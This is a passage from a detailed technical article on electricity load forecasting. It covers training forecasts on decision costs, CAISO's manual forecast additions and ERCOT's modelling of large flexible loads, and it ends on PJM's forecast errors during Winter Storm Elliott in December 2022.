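The team with the most accurate forecasts (an average MASE of 0.65) came second, with a cost of $335,107. The winners had a MASE of 0.74 and a cost of $328,359. They chose the schedule with the lowest average cost over several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. A team from the Honda Research Institute came third with a MASE of 0.86, having forecast the buildings' load as the median of the previous eight weeks. MASE was a poor guide to cost partly because it gave all 12 series equal weight, even though one building averaged 518 kW and another 1.3 kW, and solar output was about a tenth of the load.

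The teams also used different scheduling methods, so the leaderboard doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts. Abolghasemi and Bean, who had competed in the first- and second-placed teams, ran eight forecasts and the actual loads through one scheduler in *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022). Cost had a correlation of 0.80 with the average under-forecast and only 0.08 with the average over-forecast. They explain that when the forecast for a period is far too low, the scheduler puts classes or battery charging there, which raises the peak.

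The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, although the mechanism is convincing. Seven of the eight forecasts exceeded the load by only 4 to 10 kW on average, so there was almost no over-forecasting from which to measure a correlation. The nine points also include the perfect forecast, and without it the correlation with under-forecasting drops from 0.80 to about 0.56. MAE, which ignores the direction of errors, had a slightly stronger correlation than under-forecasting both with the perfect forecast (0.90) and without it (about 0.61).

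Abolghasemi and Bean also scaled the actual values up and down by 10% to 50%. Here forecasts that were too high cost more in four of the five pairs:

| Size of error | Cost when too low | Cost when too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $32,514 | $32,715 |
| 20% | $32,646 | $33,229 |
| 30% | $32,920 | $33,331 |
| 40% | $33,842 | $33,815 |
| 50% | $34,204 | $36,338 |

Scaling keeps every peak at the right hour, so the scheduler can still avoid those periods. Under-forecasting seems to do harm when it misses a particular peak. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the solver usually stopped 3% to 10% short of a proven best schedule, and most of the cost differences are smaller than that.

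To allow for the direction of errors, Abolghasemi and Bean propose replacing the squared error with

V = average of (e²/2 + γe + εe³/3)

where e is the actual net load minus the forecast. They chose γ and ε to make V follow the cost as closely as possible, and got 1.37 and 0.58 with loads measured in standard deviations. Both are positive, so a forecast that is too low scores worse than one that is too high by the same amount. They then suggest shifting and stretching the forecast along a straight line to reduce V.

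With those values, however, V has no minimum. Its slope, e + 1.37 + 0.58e², is positive for every e, so the score keeps improving as the forecast rises further above the load. V may help to rank existing forecasts, for which its correlation with cost was 0.88, but it can't determine how much to add to a forecast. Abolghasemi and Bean give no cost for a schedule made with corrected forecasts, and they know of no real tariff that charges for the square of the peak. With an ordinary demand charge, which rises in proportion to the peak, the right correction would probably be smaller.

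## Experiments that train forecasters on the cost of the decision

Abolghasemi and Bean corrected finished forecasts for the cost of their errors, while other researchers build that cost into the training. Some simulate the scheduling thousands of times, draw a curve of cost against forecast error, and train the model on that curve instead of on squared error. Others put the scheduling problem inside the training loop and adjust the model until the final cost stops falling, a method usually called decision-focused learning. With both methods, the model may have a higher average error if that makes the decision cheaper.

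### A cost curve as the training loss

Zhang and colleagues, who simulated the grid with six generators and three batteries, built a cost curve for each hour of the day:

1. They took a typical day's load and generated 10,000 forecasts, spread evenly from 10% below to 10% above the actual load in each hour.
2. For each forecast they scheduled the generators a day ahead, then rebalanced the grid to meet the actual load. The extra cost compared with a perfect forecast gave one point on a graph of cost against percentage error.
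3. They fitted a smooth curve through the points and replaced it with straight segments, putting most of the joints where the curve bends most.
4. They rounded off the joints. Within a distance δ of a joint at error e₁, the slope moves steadily from a₁, the slope on the left, to a₂, the slope on the right:

slope(e) = (a₁ + a₂)/2 + (a₂ − a₁)(e − e₁)/(2δ)

The rounding matters because each training step is proportional to the slope of the loss, so the slope must exist everywhere. With the cost curve, a forecast that is too low changes the weights more than one that is too high by the same amount, whereas squared error treats the two equally. The size of the change also depends on the hour. Earlier researchers had derived a penalty from unit commitment simulations, but it had no usable slope, so they had to search for the weights with a genetic algorithm.

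Zhang and colleagues trained a regression and a neural network on loads from 2004 to 2006 and tested them on 2007. Besides the hourly curves, they tried one curve for the whole day and a version with two straight lines for each hour, which is pinball loss on percentage errors with slopes taken from the simulation.

| Model | Training loss | Extra cost over perfect foresight (%) | MAPE (%) | Share of forecasts too high (%) |
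|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Squared error | 24.0 | 5.77 | 49.2 |
| Regression | Two lines per hour | 23.6 | 6.04 | 54.9 |
| Regression | One curve for the day | 23.3 | 5.94 | 52.7 |
| Regression | One curve per hour | 21.6 | 5.89 | 53.5 |
| Neural network | Squared error | 22.3 | 5.36 | 51.5 |
| Neural network | Two lines per hour | 21.9 | 5.75 | 58.4 |
| Neural network | One curve for the day | 21.6 | 5.68 | 54.2 |
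| Neural network | One curve per hour | 19.2 | 5.49 | 54.3 |

Training on the hourly curves cut the extra cost by 10.2% for the regression and 13.7% for the network, or about 2.0% and 2.5% of the whole bill. The regression trained on hourly curves led to cheaper schedules than the network trained on squared error, although its MAPE was half a percentage point higher. The choice of loss therefore mattered more here than the choice of model.

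Only part of the gain came from forecasting high. The two-line version forecast too high most often but saved only about 2% of the extra cost. The hourly curves did better, apparently because they also captured how quickly the cost grows with the size of the error.

The simulation leaves out the most expensive consequences of a bad forecast. The generators are always on, so an error never starts a plant unnecessarily or leaves a needed one off. Zhang and colleagues also set the balancing capacity above the largest hourly error, which rules out power cuts. Because they drew the curves from a typical day, an error on the hottest evening of the year counts the same as one on a mild evening.

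### Fitting the forecast to the final bill

Dias Garcia and colleagues illustrate the other approach with a single plant that can produce up to 4 MWh in an hour at $10 each. Load will be either 0 or 2 MWh, with equal probability. Each missing megawatt-hour costs $100, and a surplus costs nothing beyond the fuel. Least squares forecasts the mean, 1 MWh. The plant then burns $10 of fuel and falls 1 MWh short half the time, so the average cost is $60. Each extra 0.1 MWh in the forecast, up to 2 MWh, adds $1 of fuel and removes $5 of expected penalties, so the best forecast is 2 MWh, at a cost of $20. The quantile rule gives the same answer. One more planned megawatt-hour saves $90 if it is needed and wastes $10 if it isn't, so the best forecast is the 90% quantile, which here is 2 MWh.

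For a real grid, nobody can work out the best forecast by hand. The general problem is to choose the forecasting model's parameters θ to minimise

average over past hours of A(z, y)

where y is the actual load, A is the cost of serving it, and z is the schedule that minimises the planning cost P(z, ŷ) for the forecast ŷ that θ produces. P and A can differ, which matters because operators plan with a simplified picture of the grid. The fitting starts from the least-squares parameters. For every past hour, the program makes the forecast, solves the operator's scheduling problem, adjusts the schedule to the actual load and records the cost. It then tries slightly different parameters, keeps those that lower the average, and repeats. An exact method exists, but with only 75 hours of data it took 6,670 seconds on average, against 5.9 for the search.

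The larger tests also let the program set reserve requirements. The standard method combines a least-squares forecast with reserves of 1.96 standard deviations of its errors in each direction. One alternative keeps that forecast and fits only the reserves to the cost, and the other fits the forecast and reserves together. The table shows how much each alternative saved compared with the standard method on 10,000 new hours. A bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect.

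| Test grid | Reserves fitted to cost (%) | Reserves and forecast fitted to cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 118 buses | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 300 buses | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| 3,000 buses (ten copies of the 300) | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| French grid, 6,468 buses | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Model of the European grid, 9,241 buses | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| Model of the European grid, 13,659 buses | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The networks in the last three rows are realistic, but Dias Garcia and colleagues generated the load from a simple random process, separately for each bus, with a standard deviation of 40% of the mean. Real grid load is much steadier and rises and falls together across a region. The forecasts also covered only one hour ahead, and the model has no start-up decisions. The percentages may therefore be a poor guide to the savings on a working grid, though the experiments show that the method can handle a network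 of that size.

### Neural networks and the slope of a schedule

Trying out parameters one change at a time works for a forecast with a few parameters per bus, but not for a neural network with many thousands of weights. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, had already found a way to train networks on the cost. They split the effect of a weight on the cost into two factors:

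effect of weight on cost = (effect of schedule on cost) × (effect of weight on schedule)

The last factor is the difficult one because the schedule comes from an optimiser, not a formula. But the best schedule satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating them shows how the schedule changes with the forecast.

One experiment used more than eight years of real grid load. A network forecast the next day's 24 hourly loads, and a scheduler then chose the output for each hour, with a limit on how fast output could change. The cost was 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, plus a small squared penalty. Over 1.75 years of test data, the network trained on this cost reduced it by 38.6% compared with a network trained on squared error, although the squared-error network had the lower RMSE.

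The penalties are stylised, so the 38.6% is not a saving in dollars. It also does not come simply from adding a margin, because the comparison network's scheduler already allowed for the 100-to-1 penalties. But that scheduler assumed that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every hour, which Donti and colleagues knew to be false. Training on the penalties partly made up for this. A forecast whose spread varied with the hour and the weather might have captured much of the same gain. One of their artificial tests, a stock-ordering problem, supports that possibility, because ordinary training did best there when the ordinary model could represent the true probabilities.

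### Results from 2026

The largest recent gains come from systems with little room to correct forecast errors. On data from a microgrid at the Politecnico di Milano, *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* reports that load and solar forecasts trained on cost lowered operating cost by 3.8% when the grid connection was ample and by 30.6% when it was tight, even though they were less accurate. The battery in this model can't change its plan during the day, and the gains would probably have been smaller with one that responded to meter readings.

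Training on the cost of a decision works only if the cost is the right one. *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (2026) tests forecasts of renewable output used to control batteries that help steady a grid's frequency. The forecast with the lowest RMSE led to frequency deviations 2.8% larger than with no battery control. A method trained on the cost of the resulting frequency deviations made them 3.5% smaller than with no control, but another decision-focused method made them 1.8% larger.

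Gains on whole-grid data are a few percent. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* reports savings of 2.8% to 5.2% from training wind and solar forecasts on dispatch cost, using real data from nine European countries and, separately, the four German grid zones. The cost-trained forecasts and those they were compared with all had to use a fixed safety margin of one standard deviation, so some of the saving may come from training that made up for a badly chosen margin. The model also has no reserves. Zhou and colleagues, whose results the paper cites, included reserves in a test on a 14-bus grid and saved 0.8% to 2.0%. The two grids are too different for a clean comparison, but one would expect a smaller gain if reserves already cover some of the forecast error.

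Decision-focused training did worse in the comparison with the strongest conventional forecasts. In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) forecast electricity prices, not load, for a battery trading on the Indian market. Over 1,158 days, the best of five decision-focused methods had a regret of about 290,000 rupees per megawatt-year, compared with 317,000 for the regression it started from. A plain average of a regression, boosted trees and a LASSO (a regression that drops weak inputs), all trained for accuracy, had a regret of 243,000. Choosing the decision-focused settings with hindsight didn't change the order. The gap between the average and the best decision-focused method is only 0.7% of the profit with perfect foresight, but it suggests that some published gains from decision-focused training would shrink against a better conventional forecast.

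It is still unknown whether the gains would hold on a real grid, mainly because of start-up decisions. The slope that Donti and colleagues rely on exists only when the schedule changes smoothly, and start-up decisions make the schedule change in jumps. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* leaves out unit commitment for this reason and because including it would make each solution 100 to 1,000 times slower. According to the Milan study, other researchers have lowered unit commitment costs by deliberately biasing a demand forecast, but their search method scales poorly and depends on an artificial price model.

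Grid size is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) list earlier neural-network studies, of which those that forecast load used a 14-bus grid or no grid. They trained on a 118-bus grid scheduled over a full 24 hours and cut one pass through the training data from 39 minutes to under 10. Their scheduling problem still leaves out generator start-up decisions.

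### Biased forecasts or explicit reserves

The main objection to all these methods is that a forecast fitted to one user's costs misleads other users, as any hidden margin does. Hourly cost curves make this worse than a constant margin because they raise the forecast more in some hours than in others. This distorts the shape of the day, which battery schedules depend on.

Bias in the other direction is also possible. A battery buys about as much energy as it sells, so adding the same amount to every price affects its best schedule only through the energy lost in storage. Training on the battery's profit therefore does little to keep the general level of the forecast accurate. In the first year of the Indian data, one method that Mukherjee and Panda tested forecast prices about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour too high. This excess alone raised the battery's regret by about 71,000 rupees per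 megawatt-year, and then lowering forecasts above the legal price cap to the cap added another 89,000. In their small example, the true prices are 5 and 10, the forecast is 7 and 14, and trading costs 4. The forecast gap of 7 leads the battery to trade, and it earns 1. Capping the forecast at 10 lowers its squared error but shrinks the gap to 3, so the battery stays idle. The level of a load forecast trained for a battery could drift in the same way, which would make it wrong for scheduling power plants.

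Cost-based training also builds a policy choice into the forecast. When Dias Garcia and colleagues raised the price of unmet load from 15 to 100 in their one-bus test, the average demand forecast rose, although demand had not changed. Regulators and customers should decide how much a community pays to avoid power cuts, but they would see only a higher forecast. In New England, where the day-ahead auction must secure enough capability to cover the operator's forecast, an upward bias could also raise prices for everyone.

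The bias also goes out of date when costs or load patterns change. Dias Garcia and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method finds the best parameters for a given forecasting model and cost, but the proof assumes that neither the costs nor the statistical behaviour of load changes. The earlier supplier, whose shortfalls cost $200 per megawatt-hour and whose surpluses cost $20, plans for 10,400 MW when the mean is 10,000 MW. If the cost of a surplus rises to $60, the best figure drops to about 10,220 MW. Using a model trained on the old costs would then cost the supplier about $27,300 an hour instead of $23,700. That is still less than the $31,100 it would cost to plan with no margin, but nothing in the forecast would show that it had become too high.

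The alternative is to publish an unbiased forecast, or a set of quantiles, and account for the asymmetry when setting reserves. In the one-plant example, suppose reserve costs $3 per megawatt-hour in each direction, the 30% of generation cost that Dias Garcia and colleagues assume in their test grids. With a forecast of 1 MWh and 1 MWh of reserve each way, the plant can meet either load. Reserve costs $6 and fuel averages $10, so the total is $16, against $20 for the biased forecast without reserve. A forecast of 2 MWh with 2 MWh of downward reserve also costs $16, so biasing the forecast saves nothing once the operator can choose the reserves.

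The larger tests mostly agree. On the six realistic networks, fitting only the reserves achieved between 78% and 98% of the saving from fitting both the forecast and the reserves. In the one-bus test, the program that fitted both raised the forecast and cut the upward reserve, so much of the forecast's bias was serving as reserve margin. When reserves could vary with a signal of how volatile load was, the advantage of a biased forecast shrank further. On the 300-bus grid and its copies, however, fitting only the reserves achieved between 19% and 71% of the joint saving. Dias Garcia and colleagues had stressed these grids by tightening the power line limits, and many of the searches ran out of time, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

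Supporters of biased forecasts reply that operators can't simply switch to a better scheduling method. Their software usually takes one forecast and reserve requirements set by simple rules. Programs that weigh many possible loads are slow and need a model of the uncertainty that everyone trusts. They can also give different schedules, and so different prices, depending on which possible loads they sample, and market participants are reluctant to accept that. Some operators already raise their forecasts by hand, and a bias calculated from stated costs can at least be checked.

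This is a good argument against replacing the software but a weaker one against explicit reserves, because the reserve requirement is also a number that the software takes in. An operator can fit that number to costs without changing the forecast. The case for biasing the forecast is strongest where regulators fix the reserve rule or where power line limits stop reserves from reaching the places that need them. Even there, the operator can keep the adjustment separate from the published forecast and state the megawatts added and the cost assumptions behind them. Other users could then ignore the adjustment, and the operator could recalculate it when fuel prices or plants change. Dias Garcia and colleagues limited the fitting on their largest networks to 30 minutes so that an operator could repeat it for hour-ahead scheduling.

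## Grid operators' own forecasts and the adjustments they make

Staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, add hundreds or thousands of megawatts to its models' load forecast before the scheduling software uses it. They do this because a forecast that is too low can cost far more than one that is too high, which is much the same reason that researchers train models on the cost of a decision. CAISO's own market monitoring department has published the size of these additions and explained who pays for them.

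### What operators run, and their published errors

Large operators run several models side by side, and staff choose between them or correct the result. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, forecasts load for every hour of the next seven days in each of its weather zones. It publishes the forecast from every model it runs and marks the one in use at the time. CAISO was using machine learning by 2018. In *Briefing on day-ahead load forecasting*, Motley (2018) told CAISO's board that accuracy had improved by 10% that year. Her team had examined rooftop solar, weather forecasts, local climates, the tuning of a machine learning model and manual adjustments by staff as possible causes of the errors.

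In July 2026, staff told CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026), a public meeting, that the MAPE of day-ahead demand forecasts had averaged about 2.3% since 1 May. The figure covers the areas in the operator's new extended day-ahead market, which joins California with neighbouring utilities. It falls within the range of 1.9% to 2.7% that Hong and Lee quoted for PJM, New England and Texas.

Errors on some days are larger than these averages. Between 28 and 29 October 2025, a sudden cooling in Texas cut peak demand from 62,720 MW to below 52,000 MW. According to Enverus, which sells a rival forecast, ERCOT's day-ahead MAPE on the 29th was 5.76%, while its own was 1.35%. For the last days of the month, Enverus reports 3.06% for ERCOT and 2.33% for itself. A vendor chooses which days to advertise, so these figures are better evidence that ERCOT forecast the 29th poorly than that Enverus has the better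 model.

### What the records can show without a rival forecast

An operator's record shows how large its errors were, in which hours and seasons they occurred, and whether its forecasts tended to be too high or too low. It can also show how much of the error came from the weather forecast and how much from the load model. ERCOT's web page *Load Forecast* describes a monthly "backcast", in which staff rerun the current models with the weather that occurred. Suppose load in some hour was 70,000 MW, the day-ahead forecast was 67,900 MW and the backcast is 69,300 MW. The forecast was 2,100 MW too low, of which 700 MW came from the model and 1,400 MW from the weather forecast. This split works for each hour but not for monthly averages of absolute errors, because the two parts sometimes have opposite signs and cancel. If ERCOT has refitted a model since the month in question, the backcast will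 make that model look more accurate than it was at the time.

An operator's forecast record can't show whether another method would have done better on the same days. Comparing operators doesn't answer this either, since some grids are harder to forecast than others. Even one operator's MAPE can mislead when tracked over time. CAISO's staff expect theirs to rise as rooftop solar lowers midday load, because the same error in megawatts is then a larger percentage of load. They therefore plot the MAPE alongside each month's minimum load.

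ERCOT partly remedies this by publishing every model's forecast, so anyone can score them on the same hours and check whether staff chose the best one. But the models all belong to ERCOT and probably share much of their weather data, so the comparison is little help in judging outside methods. For any grid that publishes its load, an analyst can at least add a naive forecast afterwards by repeating last week's load, which was already available at the time.

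Operators' own targets should be read with the same care. ERCOT (2026) aims for a mean absolute error of 4,000 MW in its day-ahead net load forecast. In ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026), a weekday bulletin on conditions two days ahead, staff rate the risk as high when net load could exceed its forecast by more than 4,000 MW. A forecast that only just met the goal would therefore be off by that much on average, although net load would sometimes be below the forecast. The bulletin for 12 July 2026 rated the risk from load as low and the risk from solar as high during peak hours, so a better load model would have helped the operator little that day.

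### Why California's operators add to the forecast

CAISO's staff add to the forecast at two stages. Just after the day-ahead market closes, CAISO checks whether the market has secured enough capacity for the next day and buys more if it hasn't, as New England's operator does. Staff can raise the load figure used in this check. On the day, they can raise the load figures in the hour-ahead, 15-minute and 5-minute markets.

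Operators enter a higher load partly to cover errors in the load, wind and solar forecasts and partly because of exports. California requires suppliers to line up enough capacity for the state's own load and reserves plus a margin, but that requirement doesn't include power sold to neighbouring states. Hildebrandt (2024), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, explains that summer exports had grown for several years and were taking up capacity meant to cover forecast errors. Entering a higher load leaves the software less power to commit to low-priority exports.

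The operator changed its methods several times in 2023. In early May it began a trial of much lower day-ahead additions, and in late May staff also cut their additions in the hour-ahead market for the evening peak. At the end of June they began to set the addition in the day-ahead check with a quantile regression, which used recent errors to estimate how far net load might rise above its forecast. They chose the 97.5th percentile, a margin meant to be large enough 97.5% of the time, and the day-ahead additions rose to very high levels. The hour-ahead additions stayed low.

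On 20 July, staff added an average of 710 MW to the hour-ahead forecast between 4 pm and 9 pm. The hour-ahead market scheduled more than 8,000 MW of exports for 7 to 8 pm, and then supply and demand changed quickly. California had enough capacity for its own load and reserves in every hour, but barely enough to deliver the exports as well. The operator declared a level 1 energy emergency alert, the lowest of three levels. Staff made much larger hour-ahead additions the next day, and the additions stayed higher for the rest of the year. On 21 December the operator changed the day-ahead method again, and the day-ahead additions fell.

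Hildebrandt thinks a larger hour-ahead addition on 20 July would probably have reduced exports and left more room. That is plausible, but nobody has rerun the evening with a different figure. The large day-ahead additions already in force didn't prevent the alert, because the commitments that led to it were made later, in the hour-ahead market. A margin therefore has to be in place when the operator makes the commitments it is meant to limit.

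### Why customers pay for the extra load

Electricity suppliers pay for the additions because California settles real-time trades in steps. Staff usually enter almost the same addition in the 15-minute market as in the hour-ahead market, but a much smaller one in the 5-minute market. The suppliers buy the extra load at the 15-minute price and sell it back at the 5-minute price, which is usually lower in the evening.

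CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), which the market monitors write, gives the sizes for 2025. Between 6 and 7 pm, the average addition was about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market and 430 MW in the 5-minute market. Suppose the 15-minute price is $80 per megawatt-hour and the 5-minute price $60, which are invented figures. The suppliers then buy 970 MW more than they keep and lose

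970 MW × 1 hour × ($80 − $60) = $19,400

If the gap were the same every day, that one hour would cost them about $7 million a year, which they would recover from their customers.

The additions also help to create the price gap, because the 15-minute market has to find supply for load that won't appear. For most of summer 2023, the operator also blocked nearly all transfers from neighbouring areas in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets but allowed them in the 5-minute market, which widened the gap by raising the 15-minute price.

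Raising the forecast costs money, but it also brings in more imports and prompts the software to start or ramp up plants that can cover a sudden shortfall. Because the cost appears as a difference between two prices, customers can't easily compare it with the price of buying the same protection openly as reserve. Hildebrandt noted that the additions are often not very transparent to market participants and recommended that the operator weigh the extra cost against the gain in reliability.

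### What changed in 2025

The additions became smaller and more selective. In the day-ahead check they averaged 370 MW an hour in 2025, down from 656 MW in 2024. In the evening hours of the 15-minute market, the largest average addition was about 400 MW lower than in the two previous years. But morning additions rose from at most about 70 MW in 2024 to about 770 MW. The monitors still describe CAISO as an outlier among the areas that trade in the western real-time market, for both the size and frequency of its additions.

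It is hard to say how much of the decline came from better methods. Speaking for the operator in *Market performance update*, Bautista Alderete (2025) attributes the decline to both a more targeted process and a mild summer. Load peaked at 44,434 MW in August 2025, far below the 2022 record of about 52,000 MW.

Staff now choose a percentile for each day, usually the 50th when uncertainty is moderate and a higher one when load or uncertainty is high. The table shows how often they used each percentile and what each would have required in the monitors' simulation, which applied it in every hour of 2025. Coverage is the share of 15-minute intervals in which the addition was at least as large as the net load error.

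| Percentile | Share of days used (%) | Average addition if used all year (MW) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 52 | 0 | – |
| 25th | 0 | 183 | 55 |
| 50th | 33 | 697 | 74 |
| 75th | 11 | 1,212 | 88 |
| 97.5th | 4 | 2,224 | 98 |

Raising coverage from the 50th to the 75th percentile takes about 37 MW for each extra point, and raising it from the 75th to the 97.5th takes about 101 MW per point. The last few points take more because the errors have a long tail. About 2.5% of errors were above 2,600 MW, but the largest reached 6,500 MW.

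The 50th-percentile margin should cover half the errors, but it covers 74%. The monitors explain that the regression forecasts the largest of the four 15-minute errors in each hour, whereas they measure coverage on every interval. In 2025 the median error was about −150 MW, so the day-ahead forecast of net load was usually slightly too high before anyone added to it. The regression called for about 850 MW more than that. Planning for the worst quarter-hour is reasonable when a plant must run for the whole hour anyway, but "50th percentile" is then a misleading name for the margin. Since the forecast did not generally run low, staff were holding a reserve and entering it as load rather than correcting the forecast.

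The 97.5th percentile is harder to estimate. For each hour, the regression uses one observation from each of the past 180 days, so only four or five observations lie above the fitted line. In the monitors' replication, only 1% of the coefficients for this percentile were statistically significant.

In real time, the operator uses a related method to test, before each hour, whether every area in the western market has enough flexible capacity for forecasts made up to about 100 minutes ahead. The test's margins for forecast error come from a regression trained on errors that arise over 45 to 55 minutes, which is too short a horizon for this test. The margins covered between 88% and 92% of the errors, against a target of 95%, and coverage was worst for the intervals furthest ahead.

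The day-ahead additions cost little directly. Capacity payments in the day-ahead check came to only about $1.1 million in 2025, because most of the plants involved already had contracts to be available. That figure excludes any effect on market prices, and the real-time additions probably cost more.

Since May 2026, CAISO has bought an explicit day-ahead reserve for forecast errors, which takes over much of the purpose of the day-ahead addition. The initial target is to cover 90% of errors. In June, California's requirements were larger than needed in both directions. The operator will consider raising the target to the 97.5th percentile for every hour. The monitors warn that this could be far too high most of the time, since staff chose that level on only 4% of days in 2025. Because the reserve's megawatts and price are public, its size is easier to debate.

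### Data centres and other loads that ignore the weather

The models described so far assume that load follows the weather and the calendar. A data centre's load depends mostly on its computing work, and new data centres open faster than a model's training data can reflect. Motley (2026), in *Emerging Large Loads in CAISO*, warns that models trained on data from 2022 onwards can start to forecast too low, because they learned the link between weather and load in years when load was smaller. She adds that weather-based models are affected most.

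Suppose data centres add 500 MW of constant load every year for four years, and a regression on temperature and the calendar is trained on all four years. It fits the average level of the period, which is 1,000 MW below the level at the end, so its forecasts are all about 1,000 MW too low. A model that also uses the load from two days earlier picks up most of the growth, because that figure already includes the new load. Retraining on a shorter history also helps, but it leaves the model with fewer hot days and holidays to learn from.

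Recent load is less useful for forecasting a site whose demand changes abruptly, which CAISO calls "non-conforming" demand. If the owner registers it as non-conforming, forecasters remove it from the load history and model it separately, using schedules the owner submits. They already do this for one customer's battery of about 100 MW. But registration is voluntary, and many large sites remain in the general forecast. CAISO wants owners to supply their expected growth, typical daily profiles, schedules and metered use, and the limits on how far and how fast their demand can change.

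*ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes the Texas grid operator's separate forecasts for large flexible loads, which are mostly cryptocurrency mines. In February 2025 the mines drew about 3,700 MW and data centres about 1,400 MW. Data centres outside municipal and cooperative utilities had approval for 2,805 MW but had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, so a forecast based on their approved capacity would have been about twice their highest demand.

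Mines shut down when power is expensive, which makes their load depend on prices and on how tight supply is. ERCOT forecasts it in two ways. Several machine learning models, retrained every day, produce forecasts every five minutes for the next two hours and hourly forecasts for the next week. The other method is statistical:

1. Staff calculate the spare supply in each past hour, which is thermal capacity plus wind and solar, minus outages and load.
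2. They sort the hours into groups by spare supply and record how far the mines cut their use in each group.
3. For a future hour, they forecast the spare supply, look up the usual response and scale it to the current size of the mines.

Large customers in Texas pay a network charge based on their use at the moment of peak demand in each month from June to September, so they cut back when they think that moment has come. Butler concludes that the model should predict when market participants expect the peak, whether or not they are right. When a day in the coming week looks likely to rank among the 11 highest, the statistical method switches to the response seen on earlier peak days. The load forecast must therefore partly predict how customers will react to other forecasts, which a regression on temperature cannot learn.

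Butler found that machine learning models performed better in combination and with better price forecasts, and that deep networks were accurate in some extreme weather. But price forecasts depend on expected load, so an error in either forecast can cause an error in the other.

### What utilities need besides accuracy

A utility also has to be able to explain a forecast afterwards, keep the model working and know what it will do when its data fail. More utilities face these demands as they buy AI tools. DiGangi (2026), in *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, reports that South Carolina's state-owned utility plans to use such tools for weather, load and financial planning.

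On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for it, within 60 days. It will then judge those policies against accepted standards of AI governance. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission names "functional brittleness" among the risks, together with bias, configuration errors and cyberattacks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year. The order opens an inquiry and contains no finding that any forecast has failed. *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, from Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, proposes good practice guidance on checking AI systems.

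New York's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals set by people, which seems broad enough to include an ordinary load regression. The regression would be easier to defend because its forecast is a sum of terms. An analyst can say that temperature adds 900 MW to tomorrow's figure and a holiday subtracts 400 MW. Boosted trees and neural networks need extra tools to produce such a breakdown, and it only approximates what the model did.

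Both kinds should have an audit trail that records the inputs as they arrived, the model version, its output, and any change by staff, with the time and the reason. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. Data on staff decisions can be missing too. When California's market monitors studied the day-ahead additions for 2025, they had no data on which percentile staff had chosen each day and had to infer it from the size of the addition.

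Maintenance grows with the number of models. Each one has to be monitored, and a failure is easy to miss in a large combination, as it was for the winners of the post-COVID competition. Daily retraining, which ERCOT uses for flexible loads, keeps a model current, but the previous day's version is lost unless someone saves it.

CAISO's staff point out that high percentiles, which operators rely on for safety, are the most sensitive to outliers. With only four or five observations above the 97.5th percentile, one bad meter reading can shift the margin noticeably. The staff classify suspicious values and then discard those outside set ranges. However, this filter might also remove real extremes that the margin is meant to cover, such as an error of 6,500 MW.

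Researchers in EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative*, a programme of the US power industry's research institute, consider modern forecasts accurate on average but unreliable in extreme events such as the winter storm of December 2022, when PJM's forecast was far too low. Because the record contains few such events, they propose adding artificial variations to the training data so that models train on more unusual days.

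## The December 2022 winter storm in the eastern United States

On two successive days in December 2022, load on PJM's grid peaked more than 9,000 MW above the forecast. Winter Storm Elliott had brought Arctic air to the eastern two thirds of the United States just before Christmas, and the temperature in PJM's area fell by 16 °C (29 °F) in 12 hours, breaking the 2014 record of 12 °C (22 °F).

Two inquiries reconstructed those days in detail. One is PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The other is FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by staff of the federal energy regulator and of NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. PJM's figures are:

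| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak (MW) | 126,968 | 121,723 |
| Actual peak (MW) | 136,010 | 131,113 |
| Error (MW) | +9,042 | +9,390 |
| Error as % of actual | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Forecasts made earlier were worse. According to slides by Sotkiewicz, at 5:45 am on 23 December PJM forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8 am the next day, which was 8.6% too low.

The actual peaks are partly estimates, because they include the power that some customers would have used if PJM had not called on them to cut back. PJM first estimated the forecast error for 23 December at about 10%. It lowered this to about 8% in its *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), after learning that customers had cut back much less than it thought.

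### Two days at PJM

PJM knew that severe cold was coming. On 22 December its staff raised the forecast peak for the next day from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW. They counted on about 158,000 MW of supply, some 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak. About 139,000 MW came from the day-ahead auction and 3,000 MW from plants that PJM added in its check after the auction. The other 16,000 MW was gas turbines that owners had reported as ready to start. Then plants began to fail:

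| Hour ending | Load (MW) | Forced outages (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5 am | 88,237 | 13,449 |
| 1 pm | 115,048 | 24,032 |
| 6 pm | 130,856 | 33,040 |
| 10 pm | 133,096 | 36,054 |
| 24 December, 3 am | 121,487 | 40,243 |
| 6 am | 122,172 | 46,036 |

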